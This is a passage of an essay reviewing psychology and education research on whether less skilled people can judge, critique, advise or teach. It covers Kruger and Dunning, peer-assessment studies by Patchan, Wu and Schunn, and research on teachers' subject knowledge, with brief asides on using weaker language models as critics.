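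Some of these comparisons had two people in each group, and none of the participants were looking for mistakes. Later work also suggests that the difference is more one of degree than the original study implies. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, repeated the sorting task with three whole classes, using some of the original problems, and found a much wider spread of expertise among beginners. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that surface similarities clearly misled experts too, and that novices could use principles even though they mostly didn't.

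### Grading other people's answers

An experiment in Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) comes closer to what a judge does, though the paper is better known for its claim that incompetent people overestimate themselves. Eighty-four Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question grammar test. Each question underlined part of a sentence, and the students decided whether it was correct or picked a better wording from four alternatives. Four to six weeks later, the 17 students who had scored in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter came back to grade five other people's tests by saying how many questions each person had got right.

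The strong graders' marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the weak graders (1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, and 0 no relation). The strong graders were off by about 1.8 questions per test and the weak graders by about 3.5.

Knowing grammar clearly helped, but the weak graders' correlation of 0.37 is still well above zero. If their errors were independent, the average mark from about five of them would track the true scores as well as the mark from one strong grader. If they share misconceptions, such as thinking "between you and I" is correct, averaging would help much less. The published correlations don't show which is the case. They may also overstate how well both groups judged individual answers, because a grader who wrongly accepts three answers and wrongly rejects three others still gets the total right.

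The participants then looked at their own tests again. The weak graders had originally put their test performance at the 61st percentile on average, when it was at the 10th. After seeing the work of five people, most of whom had presumably done better, they didn't lower their estimates at all. The strong graders raised theirs, apparently because they had assumed until then that everyone else found the test as easy as they did. Good examples were not enough for the weak graders, because they had to recognize the examples as good before they could learn from them.

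Another experiment in the same paper tested whether teaching people to solve a problem makes them better at judging answers to it. In each of ten puzzles, 140 undergraduates saw four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". They had to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right choice is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break it. Many people choose A and 7, although nothing on the back of the 7 could break the rule. A random half then spent about ten minutes on a training packet that explained how to test such rules. Afterwards, everyone marked each of their own answers right or wrong.

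Among people who had scored in the bottom quarter, those with training correctly graded an average of 9.3 of their own ten answers, while those without it correctly graded only 3.5. The untrained group did worse than chance, since tossing a coin would give about five. They were approving their own mistakes, as one would expect when people use the same faulty rule to answer a question and to check their answer.

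The score of 9.3 is not strong evidence of skill at checking, because these participants had solved only 0.3 puzzles each on average, and marking all ten answers as wrong would have scored about 9.7. The training may have done little more than show them that their usual method was mistaken. It also taught solving and checking together, so the result can't show that people need to be able to solve the puzzles in order to check answers, and a list of the right answers would probably have worked just as well.

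### The statistical dispute

Most of the later debate is about the self-estimates. In the grammar test, the bottom quarter ranked at the 10th percentile and guessed the 61st, while the top quarter ranked at the 89th and guessed the 70th. The true ranks differ by 79 points and the guesses by only 9. If nearly everyone guesses "somewhat above average" whatever their score, the lowest scorers will overestimate themselves the most, even if they have no less insight than anyone else. Luck exaggerates the pattern through regression to the mean. Someone who has a bad day scores lower than usual, which can put them in the bottom quarter and makes their guess look inflated. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) attributes the pattern to the limits of the scale, because a person near the bottom has little room to underestimate themselves.

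Kruger and Dunning expected the objection. They conceded that some regression was inevitable but argued that it couldn't explain why the bottom group's errors were nearly four times as large as the top group's, or why training changed people's estimates. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* (2022), Dunning also cited a study that sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses instead of by the exam whose result they were estimating. This removes the effect of luck on that exam, and the pattern shrank but survived. In *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) replied that this result should be expected, because regression occurs between any two imperfectly correlated measures.

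Both sides also claim some support from two studies by Jansen and colleagues (2021), each with more than 3,500 respondents. The data best fit a statistical model in which poor performers are worse at judging their own answers. However, McIntosh and Della Sala note that the improvement in fit was slight and could not be seen when the results were plotted by quartile.

Direct measurements of whether people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones are more useful evidence about what a judge needs to know. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) registered their analysis in advance and tested 151 university students and graduates. In each puzzle, participants chose which of two options completed a pattern of shapes. The first 48 puzzles measured their skill, and in the next 90 they also rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 4. Someone with good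 insight should be more confident when right than when wrong.

Poor solvers showed a smaller difference. Solving ability correlated at 0.67 with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But poor solvers used the information they had about as efficiently as everyone else, and they were less confident overall than good solvers, which contradicts the caricature of the ignorant person who is always sure of being right. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that a lack of insight doesn't cause poor performers' well-known overestimation of their ability. They don't dispute that people who solve fewer puzzles also judge their answers less well, so the part of the original theory that matters most for judges largely holds.

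Checking is unlikely to be easier than doing on their puzzles, because with only two options, deciding whether the first is right is the same task as solving the puzzle. People who judge their own answers are also at a disadvantage, since they have usually already corrected the mistakes they could see. Dunning describes a class of 95 medical students, 36 of whom failed a resuscitation test. Only three of the 36 realized this at first. After they watched a video of themselves, with no further teaching about resuscitation, 17 did, though more than half still did not.

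McIntosh and Della Sala also agree with Dunning that a wrong rule can cause genuine overconfidence, which may be the most important point for training. Dunning gives the example of investing £100 for 20 years at 5% annual compound interest. The answer is £265, but some people add £5 a year and confidently answer £200. Others have no rule and know that they don't know the answer. If both groups judged other people's answers, those with no rule would err more or less at random, while those with the wrong rule would reject £265 and accept £200 every time, which is more harmful in training. A test of solving ability alone would not distinguish the two groups, because neither gets the right answer.

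### Doing and watching

All these experiments compare people who know more with people who know less, so they don't show whether a judge needs to have *done* the task or whether enough watching would be as good. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues (2008) tried to separate the two by showing films of free throws to ten professional players, ten expert watchers (five coaches and five sports journalists) and ten novices. The watchers spent about as many hours a week observing basketball as the players did. Each film stopped at one of ten points, from 0.4 to 1.6 seconds after the start, and the participants had to say that the ball would go in, that it would miss, or that they didn't know.

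| Group | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct when they gave a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Expert watchers | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The watchers got about as many right as the novices, but they were wrong more than four times as often as the players. When they did give an answer, it was less reliable than even the novices' answers. That comparison is a little unfair, because the novices tended to wait until they could see the ball in flight. The difference in wrong answers between the two groups also fell just short of statistical significance. Still, years of watching seem to have made people more willing to answer without making them more accurate.

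The players' advantage was greatest before the ball left the shooter's hand, at about 0.8 seconds. By then the angle of the little finger was the only measured joint angle that still distinguished a hit from a miss. Aglioti and colleagues also used magnetic pulses to stimulate the part of the brain that controls movement, and recorded how strongly the viewers' muscles responded. When the film stopped at the moment of release, a hand muscle responded more strongly to misses than to hits, but only in the players. This fits the idea that players recognize a bad throw by partly simulating it. In the two longest films, the ball was close to the basket and hardly anyone made a mistake, so what players learn by shooting helps most when the outcome isn't visible yet.

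This result calls for some caution. The watchers included coaches who had stopped playing about nine years earlier on average, and the results don't separate them from the journalists. It isn't clear whether the coaches had lost knowledge they once had or had never had it to a professional's degree. They were also about nine years older than the players. And people who are good at reading movement may be more likely to become professionals.

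Gymnastics offers a better comparison, because everyone tested was a judge. When 58 judges rated videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam, those who could do the skill judged it more accurately than those who couldn't. A later test on the vault found no such difference, but judges with a higher licence did better, whether or not they had ever performed the skill. Among trampoline judges, experience as an athlete mattered more than experience of judging or watching. Having performed a skill evidently helps people judge it in some cases and not in others, and nobody seems to have a good explanation of which cases those are.

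Even very experienced judges miss many errors. In *Judging the judges' performance in rhythmic gymnastics*, Flessas, Mylonas and colleagues (2014) had ten international, ten national and ten novice judges assess videos of the Greek national team's five-gymnast routines. The international judges found the most errors but still fell far below the optimum. The gymnastics judges at least had rules listing what counts as a fault. The basketball players only had to press a key, and nobody asked them what the shooter had done wrong or tested whether knowing it would have improved the shooter's throws.

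## What peer assessment shows about less skilled reviewers

In the experiments on error-finding, nobody had to use the reviewer's comments. In classroom peer assessment, students comment on each other's drafts, and the authors then revise. Teachers adopted it mainly because they can't comment on hundreds of essays themselves, but it also lets researchers study weak reviewers. Researchers can use earlier tests and grades to find out how well each reviewer writes, decide whose drafts each reviewer sees, and compare the two versions of an essay to see which comments the author acted on and whether the changes improved it.

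In a typical version of peer assessment, students upload a first draft online, and the software sends it anonymously to about four classmates, who score it against a rubric and write comments. The students then have about a week to revise. Each student is both an author, who submits and revises a draft, and a reviewer of other students' drafts.

### Marks and attainment

Peers' marks follow teachers' marks fairly closely. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, put the average correlation between the two at 0.63 to 0.69. *Peer assessment in the digital age*, by Li, Xiong and colleagues, reports the lowest figure and covers studies from 1999 onwards. Agreement tends to be closer when peers make one overall judgement using criteria they understand well than when they mark several aspects separately.

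We shouldn't expect peers' grades to correlate perfectly with a teacher's, because trained markers disagree too. In *Peer feedback on college students' writing* (Huisman, Saab and colleagues, 2017), two trained markers graded the same 26 drafts, and their grades correlated at 0.80. Correlation also doesn't detect uniform leniency, since peers' grades would still correlate perfectly with the teacher's if they were all two grades higher.

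Peer assessment also seems to raise attainment. Across 54 controlled studies in schools and universities, the average gain over no assessment was 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 62% of the comparison group. *What Interventions Improve the Effectiveness of Technology-Facilitated Peer Assessment?* also reports a gain of 0.31 for peer assessment that uses technology. The estimate for university writing is larger but much less certain. *The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing* combines 24 studies and estimates a gain of 0.91 over no feedback, with a plausible range from 0.41 to 1.42.

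More surprisingly, peer assessment had an average advantage of 0.28 over teacher assessment across the 54 studies. If only the critic's expertise mattered, teacher assessment should have done better. But the comparison doesn't isolate expertise, because peers often provide more feedback than a busy teacher can, and students may also learn from reviewing others' work.

The comparison with self-assessment is more useful, because it comes close to testing whether a critique helps more than looking at the work again. Peer assessment's advantage shrinks to 0.23 in the 54 studies, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and to 0.33 for university writing, with a range that starts at 0.01. A good part of the benefit may therefore come from having a reason to reread and revise. These averages combine strong and weak reviewers, so comparing the two takes a different kind of study.

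### What weaker reviewers notice

The most informative experiment took place in an introductory psychology course with 838 students at an American university. Each student wrote a three-page paper on whether a news site had reported a psychological study accurately, then reviewed four classmates' papers. Melissa Patchan and Christian Schunn, who study how people learn to write, estimated the students' writing ability from their college admission test scores and composition grades, and split the class at the median. They published the results in two papers, one about the students as reviewers and one about them as writers.

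In *Understanding the benefits of providing peer feedback*, Patchan and Schunn (2015) coded 8,288 comments by 186 reviewers, each of whom had seen only papers by strong writers or only papers by weak ones. Strong and weak reviewers each wrote about 44 comments over the four papers. On average, weak reviewers made 31 comments containing praise, and strong reviewers made 26. Strong reviewers made 20 criticisms, and weak reviewers made 16. The strong reviewers' extra criticisms were more about the argument and the psychology than about spelling or word choice.

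These differences are modest, with reviewer ability accounting for about 4% of the variation in the amount of praise and of criticism. A weak critic's complaints may also not track the quality of the work, which is more worrying. Strong reviewers averaged 10.2 comments that described a problem without offering a solution on weak papers, and 7.3 on strong ones. Weak reviewers averaged 6.9 on weak papers and 7.3 on strong ones.

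Patchan and Schunn think weak reviewers could probably tell good papers from bad. Neither group praised the weak papers less, and in an earlier study a course instructor also described no more problems in weak papers than in good ones, though the instructor could surely see the difference. They suspect that people have a habitual style of commenting and a rough idea of how much criticism a review should contain. If so, the number of complaints is a poor measure of what a reviewer noticed. The number also doesn't show whether the complaints were right.

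Wu and Schunn checked this in *Assessor writing performance on peer feedback*, a study of 234 students in an advanced writing course at three American high schools. Each student wrote an essay analysing the rhetoric of a short passage and reviewed four other students' essays. The researchers picked the seven problems that reviewers mentioned most often, such as an unclear thesis or too little evidence, and trained coders to determine which essays had each one. They could then calculate how often a reviewer caught a real problem and how often they reported one that wasn't there. They also knew whether the reviewer's own essay had the same problem.

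Reviewers who had a problem in their own essays were no worse at spotting it in someone else's. For three of the seven problems, including weak transitions between paragraphs, they caught the problem more often than reviewers who didn't have it, though they also seemed somewhat more inclined to report it where it didn't exist.

Experts judged whether each comment would improve the essay if the author followed it. The odds of a helpful comment were more than twice as high when the reviewer's own essay was free of the problem in question. Skill at the broader aspect of writing, such as the use of evidence in general, mattered less, raising the odds by about 25% for each point on a seven-point scale. Only about 2% of all comments were incorrect, so when weaker reviewers failed to help, it was usually because their comments were too vague or too slight, not because they were wrong. Wu and Schunn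 compare getting feedback from such reviewers to getting driving advice from someone who doesn't drive.

This is the clearest evidence in the classroom literature that spotting a fault and helping to fix it require different amounts of skill. It also suggests measuring a reviewer's skill with the specific problem rather than their general ability. Skill with one problem correlated at only about 0.26 with the quality of the whole essay, so a mediocre writer who is good at transitions may be a good critic of them.

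The result about spotting problems probably doesn't extend far. The students had practised reviewing, and their detailed rubric told them what to look for and required a comment on every aspect. A reviewer without such a list has to think of the possible faults first, and novices do this badly in studies of revision. Choosing the seven most frequently mentioned problems also favours problems that students can see. Schunn co-invented the review software that the students used and is an author of most of the studies discussed here, so more replications by other groups would be welcome.

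Weak reviewers can also give useful feedback on essays more easily than on many other tasks. An essay is partly meant to be clear to such readers, so their getting lost in the third paragraph is much better evidence about the essay than their getting lost in a proof would be about the proof. Most drafts also have plenty of room for improvement. In the psychology course, even the strong writers' first drafts averaged only 17 points out of 40, so many different suggestions might have helped. By contrast, the student who answered 266 to the problem about multiples of 6 and 10 had made one specific mistake, and a comment about anything else would have been useless.

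### Which comments authors can use

Patchan and Schunn (2016), in *Understanding the Effects of Receiving Peer Feedback for Text Revision*, examined how students in the psychology course used the comments when revising their papers. They had randomly assigned each of 189 students to receive reviews only from strong writers or only from weak writers. Two experts checked whether the student had acted on each criticism and, if so, whether the change had improved the paper. The table gives the results for criticisms of larger matters such as content, clarity and argument. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is approximate.

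| Author | Reviewers | Criticisms per author | Criticisms the author acted on | Resulting changes that improved the paper | Improvements per author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 12.4 | 38% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Weak | Strong | 15.7 | 27% | 20% | 0.7 |
| Strong | Weak | 11.7 | 29% | 22% | 0.6 |
| Strong | Strong | 14.0 | 33% | 29% | 1.2 |

Weak authors received more criticism from strong reviewers, but they acted on a smaller share of it, and the changes they made were less likely to help. Patchan and Schunn conclude that weak authors gain more from weak reviewers, while strong authors do equally well with either.

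The second half of that conclusion is less secure than the first, because it rests on the lack of statistically significant differences between the two groups of strong authors. Both differences favour strong reviewers, and together they imply nearly twice as many improvements per author with them. The figures fit the idea that authors do best with reviewers of their own level at least as well as the idea that strong authors can use anyone's comments. If the first idea is right, a weak critic would handicap a strong student, which is the situation that matters most when a small model criticises a larger one.

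Patchan and Schunn suggest that weak authors get less from strong reviewers because strong reviewers describe problems at a level weak authors can't work with. In another experiment, cited by Huisman and colleagues, detailed comments from a highly competent peer went with more negative feelings and less effective revision, perhaps because the recipients became passive. That social explanation can't apply here, because the reviews were anonymous and the authors didn't know how able their reviewers were. Another possibility is that strong reviewers pointed out harder problems. Adding a missing counter-argument takes more work than rewording a topic sentence, and authors who have more comments than they want to deal with may pick the easy ones. Nobody rated how difficult the comments were to act on, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

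By contrast, Wu and Schunn found that more skilled reviewers write more helpful comments. But their experts judged what would happen if the author followed the advice, while Patchan and Schunn recorded what authors actually did, so a comment can score well on the first measure but poorly on the second. The findings could both be right if better writers make better suggestions that weaker writers are less able to carry out.

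This experiment supports only cautious conclusions, though. The interaction between author and reviewer ability was statistically clear but explained only about 1% of the variation in the outcomes. Differences between authors accounted for about 43% of the variation in whether an author acted on a criticism of a larger matter, while differences between reviewers accounted for only about 7%. Authors evidently differ a great deal in how willing they are to revise.

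A smaller experiment that Patchan, Schunn and two colleagues published in 2013 found the reverse pattern, with weak authors acting on the most comments when their reviewers were strong. The reviewers in that study saw a mixture of good and bad papers, which may have helped the strong reviewers adjust their comments to the author, but this is a guess. Two experiments with opposite results don't justify a firm rule about how to pair reviewers with authors. Older research on group work suggests a third possibility, that students learn most with partners one level above or below them.

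Huisman and colleagues found no effect on the grade of the whole essay, which was on a scale from 1 to 10. They paired 94 first-year education students in the Netherlands based on their grades on a previous essay, some with a partner of similar ability and others with a partner well above or below them. The partners reviewed each other's drafts.

| Author | Reviewer | Number of authors | Draft | Final essay | Gain |
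|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 24 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 0.89 |
| Weak | Strong | 22 | 6.15 | 6.90 | 0.75 |
| Strong | Weak | 22 | 7.00 | 7.33 | 0.32 |
| Strong | Strong | 26 | 6.72 | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Both kinds of author gained slightly more from a weak reviewer, but the differences are tiny compared with the variation between individuals. The study was too small to show that reviewer ability is irrelevant. For weak authors, the results are compatible with a strong reviewer adding or subtracting about one grade point, nearly twice the average gain of 0.53.

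The measure of ability was also weak. The previous essay grade correlated at only 0.24 with the grade for the new draft, so many of the "strong" reviewers may not have been particularly good at this assignment. The number of comments an author received on content, structure or style didn't predict the final grade either. If the comments made little measurable difference, the reviewers' skill is unlikely to have made much.

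All of these studies cover a narrow range of ability. Dutch university students have mostly passed through the same demanding type of secondary school, and the American high school students had all chosen an advanced course. In the psychology course, the two halves of the class differed by 2.8 standard deviations on the measure of ability, but their first drafts differed by only about 0.6. None of the studies included professional writers or reviewers who could barely write an essay. The studies show that moderate differences in skill between reviewers have small and inconsistent effects on revision, but they can't show how low a reviewer's skill can be before the feedback stops being useful.

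### Several reviewers instead of one

Students in most of these courses get feedback from several peers, which may make up for some of the reviewers' lack of skill. How much it helps depends on the kind of feedback and on whether the reviewers make the same mistakes.

The usual way to combine peers' marks is to average them. Suppose the error in each peer's mark out of 100 has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent, the error in the average of four marks has a standard deviation of 5 points. But suppose half the variance comes from a misconception the whole class shares, such as the belief that long words are a sign of good writing. Then the standard deviation for the average of four marks is 7.9 points, and adding more reviewers can't bring it below 7.1.

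Comments don't need to be averaged, because one good comment is enough. If each of four reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing a problem, at least one of them will notice it 76% of the time. But if each reviewer notices the same 30% of problems, four reviewers will find no more than one would.

Real classes seem to lie in between. Wu and Schunn cite a 2019 study by Gao, Schunn and Yu in which peers mostly commented on the easier problems and rarely mentioned those that most writers had. We would expect this if people overlook in others what they haven't learned to do themselves, and a larger panel is least useful in this situation. Wu and Schunn advise teachers to save their own comments for these widespread problems. Panels of language models face a similar difficulty if the models' errors are correlated.

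Agreement between reviewers is also informative. Suppose a reviewer makes a certain complaint about 40% of the essays that deserve it and 10% of those that don't. One such complaint is then four times as likely when the problem is real as when it isn't, and the same complaint from two independent reviewers is 16 times as likely. Patchan and Schunn list the persuasiveness of agreement among the reasons for using several peers, along with a wider range of readers, more feedback in total, and the possibility that peers explain things in terms other students understand. They report that peer feedback usually helps students improve their drafts about as much as an instructor's does, and sometimes more. But when several peers replace one instructor, both the number of reviewers and their skill change, so an equal result doesn't mean that one peer is as good as one instructor.

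Pooling also leaves the author with more comments to sort through. Students in the psychology course received about 40 comments each, including 13 or 14 criticisms of larger matters. They acted on about a third of those criticisms, and about a quarter of the resulting changes improved the paper, so around one criticism in twelve led to an improvement. A weak author may not be much better at sorting comments than a weak reviewer. Patchan and Schunn think the students may have chosen the comments that were easiest to act on rather than the best ones.

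### Learning by giving feedback

When a class both gives and receives feedback, its writing may improve for reasons that have little to do with what the reviewers said. Patchan and Schunn describe a 2009 experiment by Lundstrom and Baker that separated the two activities. Over a semester, some second-language learners practised only commenting on sample essays, while others practised only revising essays using comments. Those who gave feedback improved more from the first test to the last.

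Reading other people's work doesn't seem to be enough to produce this effect. In a 2011 study by Cho and MacArthur, students who only read their peers' papers later wrote worse papers than students who also rated and commented on them. In other studies, students who only gave ratings learned less than students who wrote comments, and sometimes no more than students who did no peer assessment. Patchan and Schunn's explanation is that commenting gives people practice at revising, because both require them to detect a problem, diagnose it and think of a remedy.

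Because students also learn by reviewing, gains in attainment are hard to use as evidence about weak critics. In Huisman and colleagues' pairs, a weak author with a strong partner received comments from a better writer, but also had a better essay to study and fewer faults to practise on. These influences could cancel out. Classroom results are also a limited guide for developers who train only the student model and leave the critic unchanged. The critic then learns nothing from criticising, so any benefit has to come from the feedback the student receives.

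Nearly all the evidence on reviewer ability concerns revisions of the same essay, and Patchan and Schunn call for studies of whether authors' writing improves in the long run. Yang and Schunn (2026), in *Beyond small gains*, look at performance on the next assignment, but for the students who gave feedback rather than those who received it. They picked six assignments after which students who had written longer comments clearly did better next time, relative to their classmates, and six after which such students did only slightly better. The assignments came from a large collection of university courses that used the same review software. Yang and Schunn coded 599 long comments from these assignments.

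The two sets of comments were about equally long, but reviewers in the first group made about 50% more specific points about content per comment (1.56 against 1.07) and fewer than half as many points about form, such as grammar or citation style (0.26 against 0.56). A ratio of about three specific points about content to one about form separated the two groups, with two exceptions among the twelve assignments. Yang and Schunn explain both exceptions after the fact, which makes the dividing line less convincing.

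The study compares assignments chosen for their extreme results, so it can't show that the type of comment caused the learning. An assignment that invites discussion of ideas might also teach more in other ways. Yang and Schunn didn't compare strong and weak reviewers, but in the psychology course strong reviewers wrote more criticism of content, the kind of comment associated with learning in Yang and Schunn's study. If the connection is causal, peer assessment would teach the most to reviewers who already write well.

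## Whether the best performers give the best advice and teaching

Classroom reviewers respond to an existing draft. A lot of help comes earlier, as general advice or lessons, and most people assume they should ask the best performers for it.

### Advice from good and bad players

*Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) tested the assumption that the best performers give the best advice, in a series of studies with 8,693 participants. In the main task, Word Scramble, players had 60 seconds to find as many words as they could in a four-by-four grid of letters. Each letter in a word had to touch the next, and a word couldn't use the same square twice.

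In the first study, more than 1,100 people played three rounds and then said which of 100 earlier players they would like advice from. They strongly preferred the top scorers. In the second, 100 people played six rounds, wrote advice for future players and rated its quality. The best players thought they had written the best advice. The researchers then recruited another 2,085 people and randomly assigned them to play six rounds with or without advice. Those in the advice group read one randomly chosen adviser's tips after their first round.

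Players did better after reading advice, but the top scorers' advice was no more helpful on average than anyone else's. An experiment with darts had similar results, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice*.

The recipients nevertheless believed that the top performers' advice had helped them more, although nobody had told them how well their adviser played. To find out why, Levari and colleagues had two assistants, who didn't know the hypotheses, code the advice for seven properties, such as how authoritative, articulate or obvious it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted both how helpful people found the advice and how much they thought they had improved, but it didn't predict how much they actually improved. Developers who choose a critic by asking people which criticism looks most helpful could likewise end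 up with the one that makes the most suggestions.

Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, we can rule out that good advisers got more motivated or more talented recipients. But they didn't assign the advisers' skill levels. The experiment therefore shows that choosing a better player doesn't get you better advice, at least in these games, but it doesn't show whether the quality of an adviser's advice would change if they became a better player.

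It also tested advice over a very short period. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, points out that people may have been able to follow only one good suggestion at a time, and that a longer list might have helped more with time to absorb it. She also distinguishes advice on how to do something from advice on what to do. For example, a successful investor who can't teach investing may still be worth listening to about which shares to buy.

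The most important limitation for a question about critics is probably that the advisers never saw the recipients play, so they could give general tips like "look for plurals" but not feedback like "you keep missing plurals". If skill mainly helps people see what someone else is doing wrong, this experiment would miss most of the value of skill. Some evidence also suggests that an adviser's expertise can matter. National Affairs' *No Clue*, a collection of research summaries, describes experiments in which people often chose advisers who were positive about them, and relying on positivity over expertise could slow their improvement.

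### Why skill can get in the way

Levari and colleagues suggest that skilled people may leave out the basics because they no longer think about them. Someone who has played baseball since childhood may not think to tell a beginner how to hold the bat. Good performers may also be poor communicators. The word game did not directly test either explanation, but other researchers have studied how well experts understand what beginners find difficult.

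Pamela Hinds called one such problem the curse of expertise in a 1999 paper. According to a brief account by Think Insights, a consultancy website, experts who predicted how novices would perform were consistently overconfident and underestimated how many errors the novices would make. This is a special case of the curse of knowledge, the tendency to overestimate how much of your own knowledge other people share.

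Economists have modelled the curse of knowledge by treating an expert's prediction of a novice's performance as a weighted average of the expert's own performance and the novice's. Suppose an expert would make 2 mistakes on a task and a novice would make 12. If the expert puts a weight of 0.4 on her own performance and 0.6 on the novice's, she will predict that the novice makes 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 12 = 8 mistakes. Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to reduce it.

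*The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* separates two errors in judging what novices know. People studied trivia questions and estimated how many novices could answer each one. Their estimates could be too high overall, or they could fail to distinguish the hard questions from the easy ones. A critic who slightly underestimates how hard everything is can compensate by explaining everything more fully, but one who misjudges which parts are hard will put the extra explanation in the wrong place.

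Research on algebra teaching provides an example of this second mistake. Consider three versions of a problem:

- Ana earns £3 an hour and gets £10 in tips. She takes home £31. How many hours did she work?
- If you multiply a number by 3 and add 10, you get 31. What is the number?
- Solve 3x + 10 = 31.

A beginner can solve the first version without an equation, by subtracting the tips and dividing by the hourly wage. But the third version looks easiest to someone who knows algebra, because the other two seem to require translating words into an equation first. When Nathan and colleagues asked 67 teachers to rank matched problems of these kinds, 76% predicted that pupils would find the equations easiest, but the pupils found them hardest.

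*Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (Nathan and Petrosino, 2003) studied 48 trainee secondary school teachers. Those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to think that pupils must master equations before they can solve story problems, regardless of their training programme or what they planned to teach. *An investigation of teachers' beliefs of students' algebra development* (Nathan and Koedinger, 2000) found that high school teachers predicted pupils' performance least accurately and middle school teachers most accurately.

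Knowing more mathematics may not have caused these mistakes. Nathan and Koedinger think textbooks that put equations first also influenced the teachers, and middle school teachers may simply see more beginners. These studies also measured what teachers believed about pupils, not how much their pupils learned. Knowing the subject well might still help a teacher's pupils more than the blind spot harms them.

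### What teachers need to know

To find out whether subject knowledge helps, researchers can't just compare the pupils of more and less knowledgeable teachers, because knowledgeable teachers often work in better-off schools. Metzler and Woessmann (2010), in *The Impact of Teacher Subject Knowledge on Student Achievement*, found a way around this using a national assessment in Peru that tested both sixth-grade pupils and their teachers in mathematics and reading. They looked at 4,302 pupils who had the same teacher for both subjects, in schools with only one sixth-grade class. In simplified form, they estimated

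pupil's maths score − pupil's reading score = β × (teacher's maths score − teacher's reading score) + other differences between the subjects.

Anything that affects both subjects equally cancels out, including family income, the pupil's general ability and the teacher's skill at keeping order. Parents and head teachers also had little chance to match pupils who were good at mathematics with teachers who were good at it.

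The estimate of β was 0.047, with all scores measured in standard deviations. This is too low, because the teacher tests were imprecise and subtracting one imprecise score from another increases the error. Only about 46% of the variation in the measured differences between teachers' two scores reflected real differences in knowledge. Dividing 0.047 by 0.46 gives a corrected effect of about 0.10. Moving a pupil from a teacher at the 5th percentile of subject knowledge to one at the median would therefore raise the pupil's score by about 0.17 standard deviations by the end of the year. In the journal version, Metzler and Woessmann (2012) put the effect at about 0.09 for mathematics. The effect for reading was significantly smaller and mostly not distinguishable from zero.

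This is fairly strong evidence that a teacher's knowledge of mathematics affects what pupils learn, even though nobody assigned knowledge at random. But the effect is modest, and part of it may come from knowing how to teach mathematics rather than from being able to solve problems. A teacher who knows more mathematics than grammar may also know more about how to teach it, and subtracting the scores doesn't remove that difference. Metzler and Woessmann also warn that the result may not apply to richer countries, because average achievement in Peru was very low.

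In *Teachers’ Mathematical Knowledge, Cognitive Activation in the Classroom, and Student Progress* (2010), Baumert, Kunter and colleagues measured teachers' knowledge of mathematics separately from their knowledge of how to teach it. They tested 181 German mathematics teachers and followed 4,353 of their pupils from the end of grade 9 to the end of grade 10. To test knowledge of mathematics, they asked, for example, whether 0.999… equals 1, and why. To test knowledge of teaching, they asked for as many ways as possible of explaining to a pupil why (−1) × (−1) = 1. They also asked for a parallelogram whose area pupils might fail to work out as base times height. A good example is a parallelogram that leans so far that the line measuring its height falls outside the shape.

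Teachers' knowledge of mathematics and their knowledge of teaching both predicted pupils' progress, but knowledge of teaching predicted it better. Among schools of the same type, the standardized coefficients were 0.42 for knowledge of teaching and 0.30 for knowledge of mathematics. The researchers estimated that if the teachers of two similar classes were two standard deviations apart in knowledge of teaching, the classes would differ by about 0.33 standard deviations after a year, nearly as much as pupils' average progress over the year (0.35). Teachers who knew more mathematics set work closer to the level of the curriculum, but the work didn't demand more thought, and pupils didn't report getting more individual support.

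Knowledge of mathematics still seems to matter. It had a correlation of 0.79 with knowledge of how to teach mathematics, so their effects are hard to separate, and Baumert and colleagues argue that teachers can't learn much about teaching mathematics without knowing the mathematics. Teachers trained for Germany's academic schools had taken about a third more mathematics courses than those trained for other schools, but no more courses in teaching methods. They still scored 0.43 standard deviations higher on knowledge of teaching. Among teachers with equal knowledge of mathematics, however, those trained for other schools scored slightly higher. Baumert and colleagues also cite an earlier case study of a Ms Daniels, who had a reasonable grasp of dividing fractions but couldn't show her class a correct representation of the problem.

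The German study is weaker evidence of causation than the Peruvian one. Baumert and colleagues adjusted for pupils' earlier mathematics results, reading, general mental ability and family background, but better teachers may have had classes that would have progressed faster with any teacher.

### Knowing the wrong answer

The American Federation of Teachers' *Understanding Misconceptions* describes how Philip Sadler, Gerhard Sonnert and colleagues tested a more specific kind of teaching knowledge, knowing which mistakes pupils make. They gave the same 20 multiple-choice science questions to 181 American middle school teachers and their 9,556 pupils, and asked the teachers to predict the pupils' most common wrong answer to each question. One question was about what happens to the wax when a candle burns. Only 17% of pupils knew that it turns into invisible gases, while 59% thought that it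 all melts and drips to the bottom of the holder.

On twelve questions, at least half of the pupils who answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer. Teachers answered about 83% of these questions correctly but predicted the popular wrong answer for only 43% of them. Pupils made moderate gains over the year when their teacher knew both the right answer and the popular wrong one, but only small gains when the teacher knew just the right answer. On the other eight questions, it was enough for the teacher to know the right answer. Among pupils who did well on a few reading and arithmetic questions, gains on these eight were nearly twice as large when the teacher knew the right answer as when the teacher did not.

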